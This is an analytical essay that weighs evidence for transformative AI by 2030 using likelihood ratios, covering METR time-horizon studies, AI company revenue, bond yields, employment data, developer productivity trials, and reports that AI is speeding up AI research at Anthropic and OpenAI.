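METR has checked this last worry by leaving out the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is very good at a few of them, which is another sign of how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

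*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* includes a reply from one of the paper's authors, who says the sample is small because they made the fewest tasks they could while keeping acceptable error bars.

Even if the 50% success threshold and inexperienced testers made every horizon ten times too long, the doubling time would still be correct. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which would delay any given milestone by about 13 months on the fast trend and 23 on the slow one. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, though the horizons differed greatly in length. This argument fails if the gap between tests and real work is growing.

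Naam estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives a task length 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend implies.

OpenAI's own data are more mixed. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the company's systems' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's curve to these two points for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, which supports Naam. But the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. This rate is between the fast and slow trends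 and gives almost no reason to prefer either. A curve fitted to only two points is unreliable, and researchers may be giving the models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Experiments show that AI is weak at messier work, but not whether it is catching up. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, the final balance rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, but its designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. An AI system that runs a real café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them, and it spent most of the café's $18,000 in two months. Wiblin would change his views a lot if a business like this started to compete successfully with human managers.

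A forecaster who accepts the sceptical case can still use METR's measurements, but should set the probabilities of transformative AI under the fast and slow trends closer together, because the doubling time matters less. If those probabilities are 0.25 and 0.15, a likelihood ratio of 5.7 in favour of the fast trend becomes a ratio of only about 1.2 in favour of near-term transformative AI.

### Reactions to METR's work

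Kwa and colleagues' paper spread quickly in 2025, and people disagreed about what it meant. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that many readers took it as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, but that it was mainly evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Marcus praised the care in the technical paper but thought METR's blog and tweets dropped its qualifications. In a METR note of January 2026, one of the main authors agreed that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support, although he stands by the core results.

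The same paper could reasonably push forecasts in opposite directions. A seven-month doubling time makes AGI by 2027 hard to reach, so someone who had given that a 50% chance should have lowered their estimate. But if someone had given it only 5% because they thought AI wasn't improving in any consistent way, they should have raised theirs.

Later results also soon cast doubt on some conclusions that people drew from individual measurements. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another reader called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the fastest curve for this horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. By Naam's account, Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind that curve.

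Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours by early March and that her forecast seemed much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and the lower end of its interval was no higher than the previous model's estimate.

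The reaction to the November report on Anthropic was stronger. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably happen in 2027 after all. Zvi had already expected a speed-up of this size, so he made only minor updates, and he told people making large updates that their earlier estimates must have been wrong. Both responses can be correct applications of Bayes' rule.

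Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying that it could help competitors. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Outsiders must therefore trust METR's judgment, and some critics doubt its independence because it relies on Anthropic for access. Whatever the hidden data show, the chance that METR is mistaken limits how far outsiders should update, as with any test that might be flawed.

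## Revenue, financial markets and employment

Revenue is a more direct sign than test scores of whether AI can do work that people will pay for. Sceptics who distrust benchmarks therefore have reason to give it more weight.

### Christiano and Byrnes on the first billion dollars

In a 2023 online thread, *paulfchristiano's shortform*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued about what AI's revenue shows. Christiano guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion that year and were on track for $10 billion within another two or three years.

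Christiano cited two observations as evidence for the claim that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to a transformation. Deep learning seemed able to automate real human cognitive work, and revenue and investment were rising extremely fast. He thought both were practically certain if the claim was true. If it was false, he gave them a probability of perhaps 25%, which he considered generous to people who doubted the claim. The likelihood ratio is then at least 1 / 0.25, or 4.

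Christiano said he had updated "by about a factor of 2", from 25% to 50%. That doubles the probability but triples the odds, from 1:3 to 1:1. His own numbers implied a likelihood ratio of 4, which would have taken him to odds of 4:3, or 57%. He moved a little less than that, perhaps because his 25% already included some of the evidence.

Byrnes objected to the 25%. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. He thought no one could ever have reasonably predicted that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion a year. Christiano's theory predicted that the industry would exceed $1 billion, which was obvious, and that it would eventually exceed $100 trillion, which was controversial. Byrnes argued that only the controversial prediction can test the theory. If AI had a 95% probability of earning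 its first billion even without a coming transformation, the likelihood ratio from reaching that mark can't exceed about 1.05.

Christiano replied that few people could have been sure beforehand that training a system to imitate human text would produce the abilities behind the revenue, such as handling customer support, writing marketing copy and helping software engineers. Byrnes agreed that anyone who hadn't expected those abilities should update on them, but he didn't think the revenue figure added anything after that update. He was mostly surprised that it was so low.

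Byrnes is right about the first billion. But Christiano's 25% covered what the systems could do as well as what they earned, and much of the disagreement comes from how surprised each of them was by those abilities.

Another participant accepted the factor of 4 but asked why Christiano called it considerable. The participant argued that it is only two bits, so people who were confident that language models would never become transformative would still be confident. Christiano answered that in messy fields, a factor of 2 is about as much evidence as people normally get for one realistic view over another. Ten such factors take someone from 99.9% to 50%, so people can't keep ignoring a couple of them every few years.

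### Where revenue might level off

Christiano also asked Byrnes for a probability distribution over the level at which revenue would stop growing. Byrnes had suggested that AI short of AGI might become about as important as the internet or the car and then plateau. Christiano asked whether revenue of $10 billion a year, or $100 billion, would be any evidence against such a plateau. If all the probability lay between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, he wanted to know why $1 trillion was possible and $10 trillion was not.

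We can turn this into a calculation. Suppose that if AI isn't going to be transformative, its revenue will level off somewhere between $1 billion and $10 trillion a year, and that each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the plateau. There are four such factors. Suppose also that revenue is certain to pass any level in the range if AI is going to be transformative. Once revenue passes R dollars a year,

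likelihood ratio = 4 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

because 13 is the logarithm of $10 trillion. At $100 billion, two of the four factors of ten are gone. A plateau had an even chance of stopping revenue before then, so the ratio is 2.

The result depends on the range, as this table shows.

| Annual revenue passed | Plateau between $1 billion and $10 trillion | Plateau between $1 billion and $1 trillion | Plateau between $1 trillion and $10 trillion |
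| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| $135 billion | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1 |
| $1 trillion | 4 | Plateau ruled out | 1 |
| $3 trillion | 7.6 | Plateau ruled out | 1.9 |

Christiano's original version started at $10 million. He was arguing about "takeoff speed", or how large AI's economic impact will be before growth becomes explosive, and he spread the fast-takeoff prediction over six factors of ten. That gives a ratio of 1.5 at $1 billion and 3 at $100 billion. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives 2 again, so the lower limit only affects how much of the evidence had already arrived by 2023.

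Byrnes complained that this put words in his mouth. He said that a belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about the revenue of systems that aren't AGI, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He would estimate that revenue from what the systems can do and how big their markets are. This is reasonable, but his estimate would still be a probability distribution, and some revenue figures would be unlikely under it. Byrnes said he expected language models to level off at a point where they mostly assist skilled people instead of replacing them. He gave no dollar figure, so it is hard to say how much evidence has accumulated against his view.

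Christiano conceded that this kind of evidence could never support a fast takeoff. If Alice expects the world to end at a fixed time and Bob thinks it could end at any moment before then, Bob's view becomes less likely every day that nothing happens. The plateau version is fairer in this respect because revenue can stop growing, and several flat years at $150 billion would be strong evidence of a plateau.

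### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, Sherwood News, 2026). The later figures are less certain. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) put it above $40 billion. At the end of September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion, and OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked about it. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

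If the unconfirmed reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue is about $135 billion a year, and the likelihood ratio on the widest range is 2.1. With the August figure for OpenAI, the total is $105 billion and the ratio is 2.0. With only the $20 billion that an executive stated publicly, the ratio is 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, even large errors in revenue don't change the ratio much.

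These figures are also annualised, which means they scale up a recent period to a full year, so they exceed what the companies earned over the last twelve months. Christiano warned that revenue depends on accounting details, such as whether a transaction happens within one company or between two, and thought costs might be a more reliable measure.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 for "AI will be transformative" has a smaller ratio for "transformative AI will arrive by 2030". Suppose that if it doesn't arrive by 2030, there is a 50% chance that it arrives later without a plateau and a 50% chance of a plateau in the widest range. The probability of passing $100 billion without transformative AI by 2030 is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. The ratio is 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3, which raises a 5% prior to 6.6%.

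This calculation uses the level of revenue and ignores its growth rate, which matters more for predicting dates. Going from $20 billion to $70 billion in about nine months means doubling every five months. At that rate, the combined $135 billion would reach $10 trillion in the spring of 2029. A participant in the forum discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects that a few years of very fast growth at Tesla, or in the software industry, could also be extrapolated to the size of the whole world economy. We don't expect such growth to continue that far, because we know what will stop it. Extrapolating AI revenue therefore requires a reason for growth to continue, such as AI becoming able to do most jobs, and whether that will happen soon is the original question.

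The speed of revenue growth is still some evidence. A forecaster could reasonably think that such fast growth is twice as probable if transformative AI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. The ratio would be smaller for anyone who has already updated on benchmark scores, because scores and revenue share a cause. Revenue adds evidence against the view that benchmark progress doesn't carry over to useful work at all.

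Spending on data centres shows what technology companies expect to earn. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double that. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. The investment, together with industry forecasts, implies that they expect high economic growth, though with large uncertainty. It is stronger evidence of what companies believe than a chief executive's prediction, because it puts their money at risk, but it is evidence only of their beliefs, which are based largely on the same test results and sales that outsiders see.

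### Why transformative AI might raise interest rates

Investors who don't own AI companies have less reason to exaggerate. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that these investors' beliefs should show up in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in 2040 have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone by 2040 also have little reason to save. Either way, lenders would demand a higher real rate.

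The price of a safe bond reflects how much investors value a dollar in the future compared with a dollar today, averaged over all the futures they consider possible. With a common assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value to people (a "relative risk aversion" of 2), someone who becomes ten times richer values an extra dollar only a hundredth as much. In a future of either abundance or extinction, then, the bond is worth almost nothing to its owner. If investors think there is a probability q of such a future before the bond pays out in h years, and nothing else changes, the bond's yearly yield rises by about

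−ln(1 − q) / h

A 20% chance of transformative AI within 30 years would add only 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year yield, while a 20% chance within ten years would add 2.2 points to the ten-year yield, which would be much easier to detect. Low rates are therefore much better evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI within a decade than that they give it no chance.

When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also uses interest rates as part of a case against AGI. It adds that if investors expected AGI, companies that AGI could replace should be cheap and companies that own or complement it should be expensive. In a March 2026 interview, Halperin was still explaining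 why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

How much the absence of a rise in long-term interest rates should lower a forecast depends on how well informed markets are. Suppose that if transformative AI is not coming by 2030, there is a 5% chance that expectations about AI would have clearly raised long-term rates by now. If it is coming by 2030 and markets are well informed, that chance might be 80%. The absence of a rise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.95, or 0.21, which lowers a 5% prior to about 1%. If markets are little better informed than anyone else, the chance of a rise might be only 20% even if transformative AI is coming by 2030. The ratio is then 0.84, which lowers the 5% prior only to about 4%.

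Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory on the grounds that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mostly brings new products, such as treatments that nobody can buy today, people might want more money in the future rather than less. Other forces also affect rates, so a forecaster can't infer AI's effect from the level of rates alone. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about AI's effect on rates, and mention one governor's argument that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing the natural rate of interest strongly downwards.

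### Bond yields when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate AI's effect by looking at how bond yields change when new models come out. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If investors learn something about AI's future from these releases, and no other important news regularly coincides with them, the average change in yields should reflect what investors learned.

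US government bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasted for about six weeks after a model's release. Most of it began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which might be because outside testers had early access to some of the models. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the analysis. After they corrected for testing many bonds, the result was significant for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release (p = 0.039) but not for a window of 30 (p = 0.13).

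They then divided the releases by whether the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, moved earlier or later. It moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, where the fall was significant for both windows, and did not change significantly around the second. The effect was in the same direction in each of three periods, roughly 2023, 2024 and 2025, but it was no longer significant when some sets of two or three dates were removed. One of the dates was 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

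So yields fell when there was good news about AI progress, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument seems to predict. In a simple model with relative risk aversion of 2, the average release would have lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Investors might react this way if they decided that AI will be useful but ordinary, but it is odd that they would do so mainly when other forecasters are predicting that AGI will arrive sooner.

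Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, discuss other reasons yields might fall without investors becoming pessimistic about growth. Faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. AI might also shift income to rich households, which save more of it and buy more bonds. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models people competing to build up wealth so that they will control more of the AI workforce, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. Blockworks reports that his second paper finds AI could cut the risk-free rate to almost zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

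If the same economist can derive either result from reasonable assumptions, neither high nor low rates are strong evidence about transformative AI until economists know which model is right. This also weakens the ratio of 0.21 above, because even well-informed markets might not raise rates.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but some of their other results make this less convincing. The S&P 500 and the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several AI companies use, mostly moved no differently around releases than on random dates. A release that changed investors' view of the next 30 years of the economy would probably also change their view of Nvidia, unless the share price had already adjusted. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models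 but rose around releases of open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bond yields may therefore depend as much on who will profit from AI as on how powerful it becomes.

Even a firm finding that investors take transformative AI seriously would be weak evidence about when it will arrive, because investors would probably react to new models whether transformative AI was five or thirty years away.

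### Adoption, profits and jobs

The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share kept rising at that rate, six points a year, it would reach half in about 2031. The survey counts firms, so it doesn't show how much work each one gives to AI.

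Large companies are expanding their use of AI agents faster, but there is little sign of this in their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

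In the best-known employment result, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, doesn't find that AI is displacing workers in general.

Critics suggest other causes for the gap. Interest rates rose and technology companies ended a pandemic hiring boom at about the time ChatGPT came out, and both would have hurt young programmers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. This makes a large early effect less likely, but it doesn't contradict the later American result, because the Danish study covers an earlier period and weaker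 models.

A possible rival cause weakens the evidence. Suppose the probability that AI alone would have produced such a gap by now is 0.6 if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and 0.3 if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. If there is also a 50% chance that something else would have produced the gap anyway, the probabilities of seeing the gap rise to 0.8 and 0.65, and the ratio falls to about 1.2.

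The next table adds similar estimates for the other results. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Result | Probability if transformative AI arrives by 2030 | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of US firms using AI rises from 18% to 22% in eight months | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Share of large companies scaling up agents rises from 27% to 40% in a year | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
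| Share reporting an effect on profit stays at 37% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Young workers in exposed jobs fall 19% behind their peers | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1.2 |

The slow spread among ordinary firms and the flat profit figure are evidence against near-term transformative AI, while the growth of agents and the gap for young workers are evidence for it. If we treat the four likelihood ratios as independent, their product is about 0.9, which would lower a 5% prior to 4.4%. They aren't fully independent, since the two McKinsey results come from the same survey, but a more careful calculation would also give a combined ratio close to 1.

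Forecasters who expect AI companies to automate their own research first would put even less weight on these figures. In their view, a shop or a hospital might hardly change until shortly before the transformation, so slow adoption in 2026 is nearly as probable if the transformation comes by 2030 as if it does not. Christiano observed that both sides of the takeoff debate expect AI to have a large effect on total output only fairly close to the point of explosive growth.

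But on the slow-takeoff view, AI revenue should also reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive. Someone who holds that view and expects transformative AI by 2030 must expect revenue to grow about a hundredfold in roughly three years. They should also expect far more than a fifth of firms to be using AI by now, and might give the Census result a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, which makes the likelihood ratio about 0.3. For them, the slow spread of AI is stronger evidence against transformative AI by 2030 than revenue passing $100 billion is for it.

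## Trials and company data on how much AI speeds up AI research

Many people with short timelines expect AI to transform AI research before it transforms anything else. They think AI will soon do much of the work of designing better AI, so better AI will arrive sooner and do even more of the work. Many people with long timelines disagree because they expect scarce chips, slow experiments and AI's poor judgment to hold research back, however quickly AI writes code.

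The two groups therefore make different predictions about what will happen inside AI companies, and those predictions can be tested well before transformative AI would arrive. For example, AI assistance might double the overall pace of progress at a leading company by the end of 2026. A forecaster might give this a probability of 0.6 if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and 0.1 if it doesn't. Observing it would then have a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise a 5% prior to 24%. In the earlier example, conclusive proof that time horizons double every four months had a likelihood ratio of only 2.

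Finding out whether such a speed-up has happened is the hard part, because it requires comparing how long the work took with how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody observes.

### METR's trials of software developers

A randomised trial can estimate how much AI speeds up software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

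The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so they weren't bad at judging their work in general.

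Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Several of these factors wouldn't apply to someone starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code. METR (2025) thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

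METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

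These problems greatly weaken the evidence. If we take METR's interval at face value and assume normal errors on a logarithmic scale, the result favours AI having made no difference to the original developers' speed over AI having doubled it by about 140 to 1. But if there is even a one in ten chance that selection would shrink a real doubling to the 18% METR measured, the ratio falls to about 3.8 to 1.

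METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem because nobody has to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot used a single task with a clear score, and it compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

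### Surveys and finished products

Surveys are cheaper than trials, but respondents have to estimate for themselves how they would have done without AI. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. It asked about value rather than time saved because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that wouldn't have been worth the time to build by hand, so counting the hours saved on it would exaggerate the benefit. On its *Featured Research* page, METR reports a median answer of 1.4 to 2 times and warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

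Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had cut the time they took by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey answers were too high by the same factor, the true multiplier would be between about 0.9 and 1.3. This is only a rough guide, because the survey asked about value rather than speed, and people may have become better at judging AI since the trial.

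Another method is to estimate how long AI-assisted work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) did this for seven of its own technical staff and estimated that they finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researcher who ran the analysis believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. Epoch AI explains why in its own analysis of engineers' output. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something else, rather than doing all the same work by hand.

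More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A simple bottleneck could produce numbers like these. If coding takes up a share s of the work and AI makes it c times as fast, then

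overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s / c)

An increase of 180% means c is 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work behind a release, the overall speed-up is a factor of 1.3, which matches the 30%. The same formula shows why AI companies' figures for code are hard to interpret.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Wiblin reports, citing the company's post *When AI builds itself*, that each member of staff was also producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work hasn't changed, even instant coding can only double the pace of research. Research could become eight times as fast only if coding used to take at least seven-eighths of the time.

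So either AI also speeds up the rest of the work, or much of the extra code is less valuable. Kwa, who works at METR, has tried to estimate from the eightfold increase how much AI speeds up researchers, but some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment. When its researchers believed they had taken a wrong turn, Mythos proposed a better direction 64% of the time. But it's much easier to improve on decisions that people already consider mistakes. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, the AI's suggestions were better only 20% of the time. AI systems also judged the suggestions, although they could see how each project had turned out.

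Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, and noted that its own models made the ratings. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of that year. It is hard to work out from this share how much faster research becomes. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, points out that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than making staff ten times as fast, partly because people must still spend time learning enough to tell the AI what to do.

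OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This fits Naam's less favourable reading of OpenAI's data, which is that the length of real research tasks its systems can complete reliably has barely grown since June.

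An outside test also found a gap between engineering and research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

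Two papers are a tiny sample, and we would expect agents to fail at this in 2026 in many scenarios where transformative AI arrives by 2030. If the probability of both failures is 0.7 given transformative AI by 2030 and 0.9 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is about 0.8. Success on both would have been far more informative, with a ratio of perhaps 3 or more.

Greenblatt had a similar experience when he gave AI systems a hard AI research task for Redwood Research. He thinks they made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and just over a week. They were poor at finding and choosing good ideas, and spent most of their effort on small adjustments. He expects AI to help most with work that is precisely specified and cheap to test, such as building internal tools or efficient versions of experiments. Most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments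 or good judgment.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic uses a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when it assesses the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the company's early evidence on this in its February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence because its sample was small and its questions were coarse and poorly framed.

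Mythos Preview then jumped ahead of the trend in April. But Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that people made the advances behind the jump without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, but "not yet" a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR saw, gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from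 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The estimates have risen with each new set of models. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Zvi notes, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's November figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models Anthropic hadn't released.

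METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also tried to establish what caused the speed-up, because a faster index alone doesn't show that AI did. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica adds that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is only 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

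METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in the latest one. Wiblin gives reasons to expect a bottleneck. If Anthropic automated all its staff, it would still need chips to run experiments and train models, and research problems get harder as the easy ones run out. An AI researcher told him that some tasks that took a year during a PhD a decade ago now take an afternoon, thanks to better tools and shared code. Those tasks became roughly 365 times faster, but the overall rate of progress stayed roughly constant. Anthropic's research team has also grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its research.

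These examples show that large gains on individual tasks can coexist with steady progress. They are weaker evidence against the speed-up METR measured in the models themselves, because any bottlenecks so far have already reduced that figure.

### How far to trust the source

Anthropic has reasons to exaggerate, since investors like to hear that a company's products are improving quickly. It invited METR in while preparing to list its shares on the stock market, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Suppose a company would report a doubling with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.2 if it were not. Its report would then have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of the doubling.

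The ratio for an early arrival date is lower. At the start of this section, the probability of a doubling was 0.6 if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and 0.1 if it doesn't. The probability of the *report* in each case includes both true and false reports:

if it arrives by 2030: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

if it doesn't: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

The ratio for the date is 0.62 / 0.27, or 2.3. The next table compares this with three other sources, using made-up reliabilities for each.

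| Source of the claim that progress has doubled | Probability of the claim if true | Probability of the claim if false | Ratio for the doubling | Ratio for transformative AI by 2030 | A 5% prior becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusive proof | 1 | 0 | No limit | 6 | 24% |
| Outside assessor using the company's data | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 3.1 | 14% |
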